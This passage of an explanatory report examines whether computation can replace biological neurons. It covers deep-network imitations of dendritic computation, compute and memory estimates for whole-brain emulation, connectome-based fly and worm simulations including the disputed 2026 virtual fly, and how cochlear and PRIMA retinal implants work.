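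The researchers' fit to the integrate-and-fire neuron shows how much this can matter. Its AUC was even higher, at 0.9971. To turn the network's probabilities into spikes, they chose a cut-off that produced false spikes in 0.2% of the silent milliseconds. That is about two a second, for a cell that fired only 2.1 times a second. The predicted spikes clustered tightly around the real ones, so most of the false ones may have been near misses. In living tissue, though, an extra spike next to a real one would look like a burst.

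### Why NMDA receptors make the difference

Beniaguev and colleagues then removed the NMDA receptors from the model cell and trained new networks. NMDA receptors are channels at excitatory synapses that need both the transmitter and a raised local voltage before they pass much current. For the cell without these receptors, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units reached an AUC of 0.9913, as good as the seven-layer network's for the full cell.

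The explanation starts with magnesium. At resting voltage, magnesium ions plug most of the NMDA channels, and as the voltage rises the plugs come out. Models of this kind use the formula

unplugged fraction = 1 / (1 + [Mg] e^(−γV) / 3.57)

where [Mg] is the magnesium concentration, 1 millimolar here, and γ sets how steeply the fraction changes with voltage. With Beniaguev and colleagues' value for γ, 0.08 per millivolt, about 1.3% of the channels are unplugged at −70 millivolts, 13% at −40, and 42% at −20.

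At an ordinary excitatory synapse, the current shrinks as the voltage rises towards zero, because less voltage is left to drive it. A rise from −70 to −40 millivolts cuts the current by more than 40%, so active neighbours make each such synapse somewhat less effective. Over the same range, an NMDA synapse's current grows more than fivefold, because the rising voltage unplugs more of its channels, and this far outweighs the loss of driving voltage. Each active NMDA synapse raises the voltage for its neighbours, so they pass more current and raise the voltage further. If enough of them are active on one stretch of dendrite, this feedback becomes self-sustaining and produces a dendritic spike.

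NMDA currents are also slow. In the layer 5 model, they decayed with a time constant of 70 milliseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the fast synaptic current. The effect of an input therefore depends on which of its neighbours were active over the previous several dozen milliseconds, and a fixed weight for each synapse can't represent this. The network has to detect combinations of active inputs on each branch, and then combinations of those.

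In a smaller experiment, Beniaguev and colleagues took a single dendrite with nine NMDA synapses from a model of a mouse cell and found that a network with four hidden units could reproduce its effect on the cell body. One unit responded when activity moved along the branch from the tip towards the cell body, the direction real dendrites have been found to respond to more strongly. Although the network was trained only on random inputs, it predicted the peak voltage for different orders of activation with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.86 for an earlier formula that scored each sequence by its direction.

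Removing the NMDA receptors simplified the branches and also left inputs to the uppermost dendrites with almost no effect on the cell's spikes. In the network for the cell without these receptors, the weights for those synapses were essentially zero. The hypothetical whisker cell would therefore lose much of its feedback. The experiment removed both the receptors' slow current and the voltage dependence caused by their magnesium plugs, so it shows that NMDA receptors make the model cell hard to imitate, but not how much each property contributes.

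### Does a neuron need seven layers?

The finding of five to eight layers became well known, but it is easy to overinterpret. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) describes what the network imitated as "a simulated biological neuron" in one sentence and "one single biological neuron" in the next. The network learned from a compartmental model, so it would reproduce any error in how that model represents the living cell. The model's synapses also had fixed strengths, so the network had no learning to reproduce.

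The number of layers also depends on the type of network. Beniaguev and colleagues called the size of their network an upper bound, noted that they had tried only two types, and released their data so that others could look for a smaller one.

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found something much smaller. The easiest way to understand their model is as an extension of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. In the worked example, the single voltage kept 95% of its value from one millisecond to the next and then added the inputs. Spieler and colleagues' model has about 20 such fading quantities, or memory units, each with its own time constant:

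new memory = κ × old memory + λ(1 − κ) × proposed change, where κ = e^(−step/τ)

The constant λ controls how large the changes can be. A small artificial network with one hidden layer computes the proposed changes from the latest inputs and the current contents of all the memory units. The same network runs every millisecond.

The convolutional network needed around 10 million adjustable numbers to reach an AUC of 0.991. The memory-based model needed about 53,000. A version that first adds up the inputs on each stretch of dendrite needed about 8,000, and one with 5,329 was still good enough. The LSTM, a standard network with memory, needed 266,000.

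Much of the original network's seven-layer depth was therefore due to a mismatch between the network and the task. A convolutional network has no memory, so it must recompute the cell's present state from recent inputs at every step, whereas a model with memory carries that state forward. Its one hidden layer feeds the results of each millisecond into the next, so fifty steps in a row behave rather like a fifty-layer network whose layers all share the same weights.

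Spieler and colleagues also tested how small the model could be. Accuracy fell with fewer than 10 to 20 memory units, or when the inputs were added up without the hidden layer. When they fitted an ordinary leaky integrate-and-fire neuron to the same data, its AUC was only 0.9117. For a cell that fires once a second, this means the model ranks about 88 silent milliseconds above the average spike, compared with nine for the good models. Adding a moving threshold, the feature that won the 2009 competition, made no difference, perhaps because the fitted models stayed below their firing threshold, where a moving threshold has no effect. So this type of model, which did very well when current went straight into the cell body, did badly when the inputs arrived through the dendrites.

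The branches in the smallest versions simply add up their inputs, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence that a single human branch can compute XOR. The 8,000-number version had 4,500 connections for 1,278 inputs, so a typical input fed into three or four overlapping branches with different weights. Comparing the branches' sums can recover some of what a single sum loses. The model also relied on information about which synapses were neighbours, and it did worse when Spieler and colleagues scrambled that information.

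One core of a modern processor can easily simulate a single cell in real time at this level of accuracy. If the program uses each of its 8,000 numbers about once per millisecond, it does roughly 8 million multiplications a second, and the core can do billions. Simulating a whole brain would take far more computation.

### Human neurons

Most of this work used models of rodent cells, and human cells may be harder to imitate. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, compared detailed models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells. Instead of looking for the smallest network that could copy each cell, they trained the same three-layer convolutional network on every cell and measured how badly it did. They adjusted the inputs so that each cell fired about once a second, since differences in firing rate could otherwise have distorted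 the comparison. Their complexity index is

index = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

which gives 0 for an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9. The human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22. Converted back, this means that the average gap between the AUC and a perfect score was about twice as large for human cells, at roughly 0.006 compared with 0.003.

Size explains part of the difference. The total surface area of the dendrites alone accounted for 74% of the variation in the index across the 24 cells. Synapses also contribute, because the human cells still scored higher, but by less, when the researchers gave all the cells rat synapses. Human synapses in these models have larger conductances and NMDA receptors that respond more steeply to voltage. Adding only one of these features to rat synapses barely raised the index, while adding both raised it clearly. With both, the response started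 to grow faster than the number of inputs once about 35 synapses on one branch were active.

A different measure gives a similar result. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a modelled human cell from the upper cortex could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell. The two results are not fully independent because Idan Segev worked on both studies, and Aizenbud and colleagues took the human synapses in their models from the earlier one. Aizenbud and colleagues also cite a 2022 study with conflicting evidence about human NMDA receptors.

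The Hebrew University presented the work, published in *PNAS* in July 2026, in stronger terms. In *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell*, Steigman (2026) writes that human neurons are significantly more complex than those of "other mammals", although the only other mammal in the comparison was the rat. She also describes a single human neuron as equivalent to a deep neural network. However, according to the scores for individual cells in Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, the three-layer network reached an AUC of at least 0.992 for every human cell, slightly above the figure that counted as a good fit for the rat cell in 2020. The two data sets differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that human cells are too complex for a fairly small network to model.

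### Learning from a living cell

In principle, a network could learn directly from a living neuron, without a compartmental model in between. The main difficulty is getting enough data. Aizenbud and colleagues trained each network on about 28 hours of simulated activity, in which they knew the arrival time of every input spike. A human pyramidal cell in layers 2 and 3 has 15,000 to 30,000 synapses, according to *Unique membrane properties and enhanced signal processing in human neocortical neurons*. An ordinary experiment could not come close to recording what arrives at all of them to the millisecond. Injecting a known current into the cell body avoids this problem but leaves out the dendrites again.

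A more practical route is to measure a cell's shape and some of its electrical responses, build a compartmental model from them, and train a fast network on as much simulated activity as it needs. Even if the network scores highly, it will lack anything the modeller left out. For example, in all 24 of Aizenbud and colleagues' models, the dendrites have no voltage-dependent channels apart from the NMDA receptors at the synapses, because good data on the others are scarce. The unusual dendritic response behind the XOR result in human cells depends on such channels, so a network trained on these models could not learn it.

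## Simulating whole circuits: the computing power needed and the accuracy reached

A single processor core can simulate one neuron in real time, but the human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The computing power needed to simulate a whole brain depends mainly on how much computation the program does for each neuron. Two reasonable assumptions about that amount give estimates that differ by a factor of 200,000.

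### Two estimates for a human brain

The cheaper estimate uses point neurons and does work at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Suppose that each neuron has 5,000 synapses and fires once a second, and that each arriving spike costs ten operations, to look up the synapse's strength, scale it and add it to the receiving cell's voltage. Then

86 billion neurons × 5,000 synapses × 1 spike per second × 10 operations ≈ 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

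The simulation also has to compute how the voltages leak between spikes. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, which adds at most another 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. If neurons fire ten times a second on average instead of once, the synapses require ten times as many operations.

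The expensive estimate gives every neuron its own copy of the seven-layer network, with its 10 million or so adjustable numbers. The program uses each of them at least once per millisecond:

86 billion neurons × 10 million numbers × 1,000 milliseconds ≈ 9 × 10²⁰ operations per second

The network recalculates everything 1,000 times a second, while a synapse in the simple model needs computation only when a spike arrives, which happens once a second. The network also has 2,000 times as many numbers as the simple neuron has synapses. Multiplying these differences gives a factor of 2 million, which falls to 200,000 because the simple model is allowed ten operations for each arriving spike.

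The higher estimate depends more on the network used to model each neuron than on the brain itself. Giving every neuron the similarly accurate memory-based model with 8,000 numbers would take about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, less than a thousandth as much. Even this is probably too high, because most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with only a few inputs each, but neither estimate includes the computation needed for learning.

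### Published estimates

Published figures vary even more. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a human brain at different levels of detail. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists three of their estimates: 10¹⁸ operations per second for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for a model that includes the cells' detailed electrical behaviour, and 10²⁵ for one that also includes their chemistry. Extrapolating from supercomputers, Sandberg and Bostrom expected the first to become possible in 2019 at the earliest, the second in 2033 and the third in 2044.

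In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated the computing power a machine would need to do what people can do, whether or not it worked like a brain. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the work to help it forecast AI, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough. The estimate is of limited use for replacing neurons, because a machine could perform human tasks without containing anything that sends the right spikes to the right cells.

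| Estimate | What the computer has to do | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Perform tasks as well as a person | 10¹⁵ |
| Cheap estimate above | Add up spikes in point neurons | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Small memory-based model | Imitate dendrites efficiently | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | Simulate simple spiking cells | 10¹⁸ |
| Seven-layer network | Imitate dendrites inefficiently | 9 × 10²⁰ |
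| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | Simulate the cells' electrical behaviour | 10²² |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemical detail | Simulate the cells' chemistry too | 10²⁵ |

The supercomputer El Capitan performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Counting only arithmetic, that is about 400 times what the lower estimate requires and about a five-hundredth of what the seven-layer networks would need.

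Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing power needed for two kinds of brain model. One uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The other gives each neuron five compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley channels, and has synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with use. They concluded that one modern GPU (a graphics processor, which does many calculations at once) could simulate the brain of a worm or a fruit fly, while a mouse brain would need a small cluster of GPUs and a human brain a very large one. They call these requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs. Neither model includes long-term learning, so a brain simulated with either could not form new memories.

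### Why arithmetic is often not the limit

Zanichelli and colleagues' figures for a mouse show that memory can run out before computing power does. Each simulated neuron needs between 0.3 and 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so simulating it takes roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second and 1 to 2 terabytes. One GPU can do the arithmetic, but even Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes four to eight of them. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that even with the simplest neurons, a simulation would in practice take about 20 GPUs for a mouse and 20,000 for a human, and says that the GPUs would spend most of their time moving data.

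Processors would spend so much time fetching data because a simulated brain hardly reuses any of it. When a neuron with 5,000 targets fires, the processor has to fetch 5,000 synapse strengths from memory, use each once, and perhaps not use them again for a second. The chip can do the additions much faster than the memory can deliver the numbers, and the gap has been growing. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak arithmetic speed has risen about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold, and the bandwidth of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, these rates multiply arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and link bandwidth by about 240, 10 and 5, respectively.

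The links between chips matter because a spike on one chip often has to reach neurons on others. The simplest message is the number of the cell that fired. Naming one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, since 2³⁶ is only about 69 billion. If every neuron fires once a second, the traffic is

86 billion × 37 bits ≈ 3.2 trillion bits per second

before the machine has copied a single spike to its targets. Suppose that the neurons are spread at random over 14,000 GPUs. The 5,000 targets of one neuron would then sit on about 4,200 different GPUs, and sending each spike to all of them would raise the total to about 13,000 trillion bits per second, or nearly a trillion into every GPU. Real neurons connect mostly to others nearby, so a good layout needs far fewer copies.

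To keep up with synaptic delays of about half a millisecond, the processors have to exchange spikes some 2,000 times a second, and each time they all wait for the slowest message. Adding processors reduces the arithmetic each one does, but it doesn't make the messages arrive sooner, and it adds more messages to wait for. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis that found memory bandwidth and the delay between chips to be the main bottlenecks for every type of neuron model tested, particularly in large networks with many synapses per cell.

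For this reason, some comparisons of brains and computers measure communication instead of arithmetic. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* used a benchmark that measures how many connections of a network a computer can follow per second. It estimated the brain's rate at between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ connections per second. Sequoia, the best supercomputer on that benchmark at the time, reached 2.3 × 10¹³, so the brain's estimated rate was between roughly equal to Sequoia's and about thirty times higher.

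### Chips that wait for spikes

A program can avoid much of this work by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many simulations instead update every neuron and synapse at fixed intervals, typically every tenth of a millisecond. A synapse that receives one spike a second is then updated 10,000 times a second, and nearly all of those updates only account for the passage of time. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating synapses only when something happens would cut the computing power needed to simulate a whole brain by a few orders of magnitude. The low estimate above already assumes this.

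Neuromorphic chips, whose design borrows from the brain, are built to work this way. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had 1 million neurons and 256 million synapses. Intel's Hala Point system, installed at Sandia National Laboratories, has over 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. That is more than 1% of the neurons in a human brain but, at about 110 synapses per neuron, only about 0.03% of the synapses, assuming 5,000 per cell as in the estimates above. The approach is less well suited to Hodgkin-Huxley models, whose variables change continuously and so always need updating. In a dense network with a lot of firing, the work of keeping track of events can cancel out the computation saved.

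### A human-sized simulation, and its speed and energy

Schons describes a 2024 simulation from Fudan University as the closest thing so far to a model of a human brain. It included all 86 billion neurons and ran on 14,000 GPUs. It covered about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of real speed, so the run took about ten hours.

The simulations are slow because each processor core has to divide its time among many neurons, not because its components are slow. A core running at 2 billion ticks per second has 2 million ticks per millisecond. On the assumptions of the low estimate, simulating a neuron for a millisecond takes about 50 operations for arriving spikes and up to 40 for its voltage, so a core that did one operation per tick could simulate about 20,000 neurons in real time. Simulating a human brain would still take about 4 million such cores, all exchanging spikes.

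The brain uses far less energy than the simulation did. It runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. If each of the 14,000 GPUs drew 300 watts, a moderate figure for such chips, together they would draw 4.2 million watts. They needed 120 seconds to simulate one second of activity, so that second would have used about 500 million joules. This is about 25 million times what the brain uses, even though the model was much simpler than the brain.

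The Fudan researchers cut the average number of synapses to 600 per neuron, which Schons says is five to ten times too few. They had no map of the connections between individual cells, so they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain. Comparing such a model with further scans would not be a strict test, because many quite different patterns of spikes would produce the same scan. A cubic millimetre of a functional MRI scan averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons, and the blood-oxygen signal takes about ten seconds to rise and fall. The simulation therefore shows that a computer can handle that many simple neurons, but it provides very little evidence about whether each one behaves like its living counterpart.

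### Fly brains built from wiring diagrams

The fruit fly is a better test, because researchers have used electron microscope images to map nearly all the connections in its brain, producing a map called a connectome. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned it into a simulation of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They based the strength of each connection on the number of synapses between the two cells, and used each cell's predicted transmitter to decide whether its effect was excitatory or inhibitory. They took the remaining values from other measurements, except the effect of a single synapse, which they had to choose themselves and kept the same throughout the brain.

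Neurons in the model stay silent until something activates them, so the researchers activated the ones that detect sugar and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps to extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When the sugar neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every simulation, but it fired in only 1 of 100 after the researchers shuffled the strengths of the connections at random. Activating the sugar neurons on one side also activated the MN9 on the opposite side more strongly than the one on the same side, which fits the way a real fly bends its proboscis towards food.

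The most informative test used 106 types of neuron from the feeding region of the brain. For each type, the model predicted whether activating it would make MN9 fire. The researchers then activated the same cells with light in living flies and watched whether the proboscis lifted. It lifted for 10 of the 11 types predicted to make MN9 fire, and for 4 of the 95 types predicted not to.

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. That overstates its success a little, because most of the types do nothing to the proboscis, and a model that always predicted no effect would have scored 87%. More impressively, it found 10 of the 14 types that do lift the proboscis, with only one false alarm. The result also depends somewhat on how strongly the model activates the cells. At 200 spikes per second instead of 50, there were five more false alarms.

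The model's errors show what it lacks. A cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but has no effect on MN9 in the model. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and Shiu and colleagues suspect that it silences another inhibitory cell that would otherwise hold back the cells driving MN9. In the model, that second cell is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. Another type, Usnea, is very important for feeding in real flies but has no role in it in the model. When the researchers disabled a gene needed to make neuropeptides (slow chemical signals) in Usnea cells alone, the effect was the same as silencing the cells. Usnea therefore seems to act at least partly through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

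Shiu and colleagues did not expect the predicted firing rates to be accurate, and they tested only whether MN9 fires at all, a much looser standard than a replacement neuron would have to meet.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tried to recover some of the cells' missing properties. Their model covers 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the fly's motion-vision system. The connectome gave the wiring, but not how quickly each type responds, its resting voltage, or the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types. The researchers assumed that all cells of one type are alike, which reduced the unknowns to 734 numbers. They then trained the model to detect motion in video clips, reasoning that a circuit for seeing motion should be good at this task. They used no recordings of neural activity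 in training.

They trained 50 versions and compared the ten that detected motion best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Experiments had already shown, for 32 cell types, whether the cells respond more to light getting brighter or dimmer. The median prediction of the ten versions was right for all 32 types, and the best single version was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells respond to motion in particular directions and that the cells feeding into them have no preferred direction.

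Versions with the correct wiring but random values for the unknowns still predicted the cells' light-or-dark preferences well, so those preferences come mostly from the wiring. They predicted the cells' preferred directions of motion poorly. Detecting direction requires a cell to compare the current signal at one point with a slightly earlier one at a neighbouring point, which depends on how quickly each cell responds. Trained versions with different values for the unknowns performed about equally well, so the training did not determine the properties of any particular cell.

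### The worm whose wiring everyone knows

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but this wiring diagram has not been enough to produce a convincing digital worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can produce basic crawling. Finding food by smell, seeking out a preferred temperature and learning remain goals, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A newer model, BAAIWorm, moves in a realistic zigzag and handles some simple sensory input.

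Circuits with identical wiring can behave differently. For example, two neurons might each receive a steady input and inhibit each other. If neither tires, whichever fires first silences the other permanently. If each tires after 200 milliseconds, the other then starts firing, and the two keep alternating in a rhythm that could bend a body from side to side.

Properties like this are hard to measure in the worm. Researchers have recorded only a small share of its ion channels electrically, so OpenWorm uses values measured in other animals. Many of the worm's neurons seem to change their voltage smoothly rather than fire spikes. Even genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses.

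The worm's wiring diagram also leaves out some of the signals. In a 2023 experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't follow the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that spread to cells they have no synapse with. Biologists have found 461 pairs of worm neuropeptides and receptors that respond to them.

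The fly results are compatible with this. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked which cells a strong signal reaches, and that depends heavily on which cells connect to which and whether they excite or inhibit. The rhythm of crawling depends more on timing and slow changes within cells, as direction preferences did in the fly's visual system. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) similarly argue in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* that many different models of larger spiking networks remain possible even with the best available wiring data.

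More computing power would not settle which of these models is right. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies a lack of experimental data as the main barrier to brain emulation, ahead of hardware and algorithms. The best recordings of the worm capture about half its neurons. In one of the larger data sets, each worm was recorded for 16 minutes at fewer than two measurements a second, too slow to show the timing of fast signals.

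### The embodied fly of 2026

A video that spread online in early March 2026 showed a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to clean itself and then eating. Its maker, Eon Systems, claimed the first full emulation of a fruit fly's brain in a simulated body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. According to Carboncopies, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm that the company had "uploaded" a fly, and the posts drew millions of views.

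The company's own technical account is much more modest. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the brain is essentially Shiu and colleagues' model, with Lappalainen and colleagues' visual system attached, and that the body is an existing simulation with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds the program does the following:

1. It turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons. Virtual dust, for example, activates touch neurons in the antennae.
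2. It updates the brain model.
3. It reads a handful of neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Two of them control turning, another sets the walking speed, and MN9 stands for feeding.
4. It passes these commands to separate controllers that move the body, then calculates what the fly senses next.

The controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, so the brain model sets the body's direction and speed but doesn't work out how to move six legs. The model lacks the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which in a real fly receives commands from the brain through more than 1,000 neurons. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each of the command neurons affects the body. They describe the activity in the visual system as somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on the fly's behaviour. They also say that the model largely lacks hunger, learning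 and hormones, and that the demonstration does not prove that wiring alone can produce all of a fly's behaviour.

Neuroscientists objected that this account didn't match the word "upload". Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* asks, among other things, whether the model showed the patterns of activity that real flies use to track which way they are facing. A lifelike video can't show this, because the body would look much the same with or without those patterns.

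Researchers at the University of Washington made the point with a parody, the preprint *The digital sphinx*, which appeared two weeks after Eon's announcement, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. They connected the worm's wiring to a simulated fly body, kept the worm's network fixed, and trained an artificial network to translate between its activity and the fly's legs. The fly walked, but worms have no legs, so the walking was not evidence that the worm's network was a good copy of anything that controls a fly.

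The preprint's reviewers at the journal *eLife* agreed with the warning but thought the experiment needed controls. The researchers had said that a randomly connected network would have done just as well as the worm's, and one reviewer told them to test this. Two reviewers pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's wiring may have supplied a useful rhythm for walking, which would make the result less absurd than it looks.

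The parody also doesn't match Eon's system exactly. Eon trained the controllers for the body but set the links from the brain to those controllers by hand, and the brain model had passed tests on feeding before it had a body. The criticism is strongest for the walking, which comes mostly from the controllers, and weaker for the decision to eat or groom, which depends on signals passing through the fly's wiring. A simple test of how much the wiring contributes would be to shuffle it, as Shiu and colleagues did, and see whether the virtual fly still cleans itself when it gets dusty and eats when it reaches the food.

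Another reviewer asked how anyone would have noticed the problem if the network in the middle had come from a fly. Watching the body would not have revealed it. A better test is to silence one neuron in the model and the same neuron in a living fly, then compare what changes. Shiu and colleagues' model did worse on this kind of test than on tests that activated cells. It identified three of the five cell types that real flies need to start feeding on sugar.

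## Cochlear and retinal implants: what they replace

Unlike the simulated flies and worms, neural prostheses have to affect living cells, and some have worked in patients for decades. Most of them still leave the neurons' work to living neurons, so whether a device is evidence that electronics can replace neurons depends on which job its electronics take over.

Cochlear implants and most retinal implants replace the cells that turn sound or light into electrical signals. Those cells have died, but the neurons they signaled to are still alive, and the implant stimulates these neurons.

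Decoders read brain activity and use it to control a machine. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in neuroprostheses*, describe a participant who used implanted electrodes to guide a robot arm in writing 1,000 Chinese characters, with 91.1% accuracy. Other decoders produce text or speech for people who can't talk.

Stimulators deliver current to change the general state of a tissue. US regulators have approved vagus nerve stimulation, for example, for epilepsy and depression, according to The Stanford Daily. Some stimulators, including experimental ones meant to help memory, act only when they detect a particular brain state, but they don't compute the signals that missing cells would have sent.

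Computing prostheses take the signals that the missing neurons would have received, calculate the spikes those neurons would have produced, and deliver the spikes to the surviving cells. An experimental device for the hippocampus attempts this, as does a retinal device that researchers tested in mice in 2012.

Suppose that the hypothetical whisker cell dies. A sensory implant could replace the receptors at the root of the whisker, but the cell in the cortex would still be missing. A decoder could read the neurons that used to feed the cell and switch on a lamp at every touch, but the cell's 3,000 targets would receive nothing. A stimulator could make those targets more active, whether or not anything had touched the whisker. Only a computing prosthesis would be designed to send them one spike for a touch and a burst for a touch that coincides with feedback. Therefore, only this kind of prosthesis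 is direct evidence that electronics can replace neurons.

Reports often blur these differences because they sort devices by the ability they restore. The "motor" group used by He and colleagues, for example, includes both the robot arm and a system that reads signals from the cortex and stimulates the spinal cord so that a paralysed person can walk. Marketing adds to the confusion. Science Corp. calls its retinal implant, PRIMA, a brain–computer interface, although it reads nothing from the brain. The review *Brain–Computer Interfaces* also lists PRIMA, but notes that it uses no real-time feedback from neurons.

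### The cochlear implant

In a healthy ear, sound makes a membrane vibrate inside the cochlea, the coiled tube of the inner ear. High notes shake the membrane most near the entrance and low notes shake it most at the far end. Hair cells along the membrane turn the movement into chemical signals, which make the fibres of the auditory nerve fire. In many deaf people the hair cells are damaged or missing, but much of the nerve survives. The implant bypasses the hair cells as follows:

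1. A microphone behind the ear picks up the sound.
2. A small processor splits the sound into frequency bands, typically 12 to 22 of them, roughly one for each electrode.
3. The processor measures how strong each band is from moment to moment and discards most of the finer detail of the sound wave.
4. It squeezes these values into a smaller range, because only a small increase in current separates a barely audible sound from an uncomfortably loud one.
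5. A coil sends the values through the skin by radio, along with the power to run the implant.
6. The implant sends brief pulses to electrodes inside the cochlea, with more current for stronger bands. Electrodes near the entrance handle the high bands and deeper ones the low bands. The electrodes usually take turns, so that their currents don't mix.

The vowel in "see" has much of its energy near 300 and 2,300 cycles per second, and the vowel in "soon" near 300 and 900. Both vowels activate a deep electrode, but they differ in the second electrode they activate, so a few frequency bands are enough to tell them apart.

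The human auditory nerve has about 30,000 fibres, so even an implant with 22 electrodes has only one for every 1,400 or so. The current also spreads through the fluid in the cochlea, so neighbouring electrodes excite many of the same fibres. Still, many adults who went deaf after learning to speak can follow a conversation in a quiet room without lip-reading, and some can use a telephone. Results vary widely between people, and background noise makes listening much harder. Melodies are also difficult, because two neighbouring notes near the middle of a piano, at 440 and 466 cycles per second, may fall into the same frequency band.

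The listener's brain also has to adapt. Speech through a new implant often sounds mechanical or makes no sense. Understanding usually improves over the first few months, although the electrodes stay where they are. Children born deaf generally do much better with spoken language if they receive an implant in their first few years. Engineers also adapt the devices. *Implications of Neural Plasticity in Retinal Prosthesis* describes years of adjusting the signals that implants deliver until they produce the desired response.

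The brain can learn to use signals quite unlike the ones it has lost, which makes a useful prosthesis easier to build. But it also means that good speech scores don't show that an implant has reproduced the missing signals. To test that, researchers have to compare the spikes the implant evokes with natural ones.

### PRIMA and the lost photoreceptors

In the retina, photoreceptors respond to light and pass signals to bipolar cells, which pass them on to ganglion cells. The axons of the ganglion cells form the optic nerve. Geographic atrophy, an advanced form of age-related macular degeneration, kills the photoreceptors in the centre of the retina but leaves many of the other cells alive.

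PRIMA replaces the photoreceptors with a chip 2 millimetres across and 0.03 millimetres thick, which a surgeon slides under the retina. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and a projector in the glasses sends the processed image into the eye as near-infrared light. Each of the chip's 378 pixels works like a solar panel, turning this light into a current that stimulates the nearby bipolar cells, so the chip needs no battery or cable. The projector shows 30 frames a second and makes a spot look brighter by lengthening its light pulse, from 0.7 up to 9.8 milliseconds.

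Holz, Le Mer and colleagues published the results of the main trial as *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in October 2025. Thirty-eight people with an average age of 79 received the implant, and 32 of them were available for testing a year later. Of those 32, 26 achieved the trial's goal of a gain of at least 0.2 on the logMAR scale, which equals ten letters or two lines on an eye chart.

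A slightly different figure, 27 of 32, became well known. The Stanford Daily reported it as the number of patients who "regained the ability to read letters, numbers and words". The figure comes from a survey in which patients described what they could do with the device at home, and was not the trial's main result. A separate questionnaire on how poor vision affected the patients' lives found no change, though Holz and colleagues think it may not have been sensitive enough for people who see so little.

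The trial had no control group, and Science Corp. helped fund it and analysed the data. However, the patients' vision without the glasses stayed the same, so natural recovery doesn't explain the improvement. Half the patients had a serious adverse event. Most of these events happened within two months of the operation, and nearly all of those early problems cleared up within another two months.

Much of the gain on the eye chart came from the camera's zoom. A person with 20/20 vision can see a gap of about one minute of arc, or a sixtieth of a degree. One PRIMA pixel covers about 21 minutes of arc, which limits the chip to about 20/420 vision. When Holz and colleagues tested patients without the zoom, using rings with a gap in them, the average was 20/417. The surviving neurons had passed on nearly all the detail the pixels could provide, but this was only about as sharp as the patients'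 remaining peripheral vision.

With the zoom, which went up to 12 times, the best result was 20/42. Zooming in leaves a very small view. The chip covers about 7 degrees of the visual field, so at tenfold zoom it shows only 0.7 degrees of the scene, or two or three letters of print at normal reading distance. Landymore (2026), in *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*, reports that Science Corp.'s chief executive, Max Hodak, compared the experience to "looking through a straw".

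PRIMA's users also had to learn to interpret the artificial signals through rehabilitation, according to NZ Optics' *Implant restores sight in AMD trial*. Six months after surgery, 20 of the 35 patients tested had reached the trial's goal, compared with 26 of 32 after a year. Changes in the settings and in which patients were tested may explain part of the difference.

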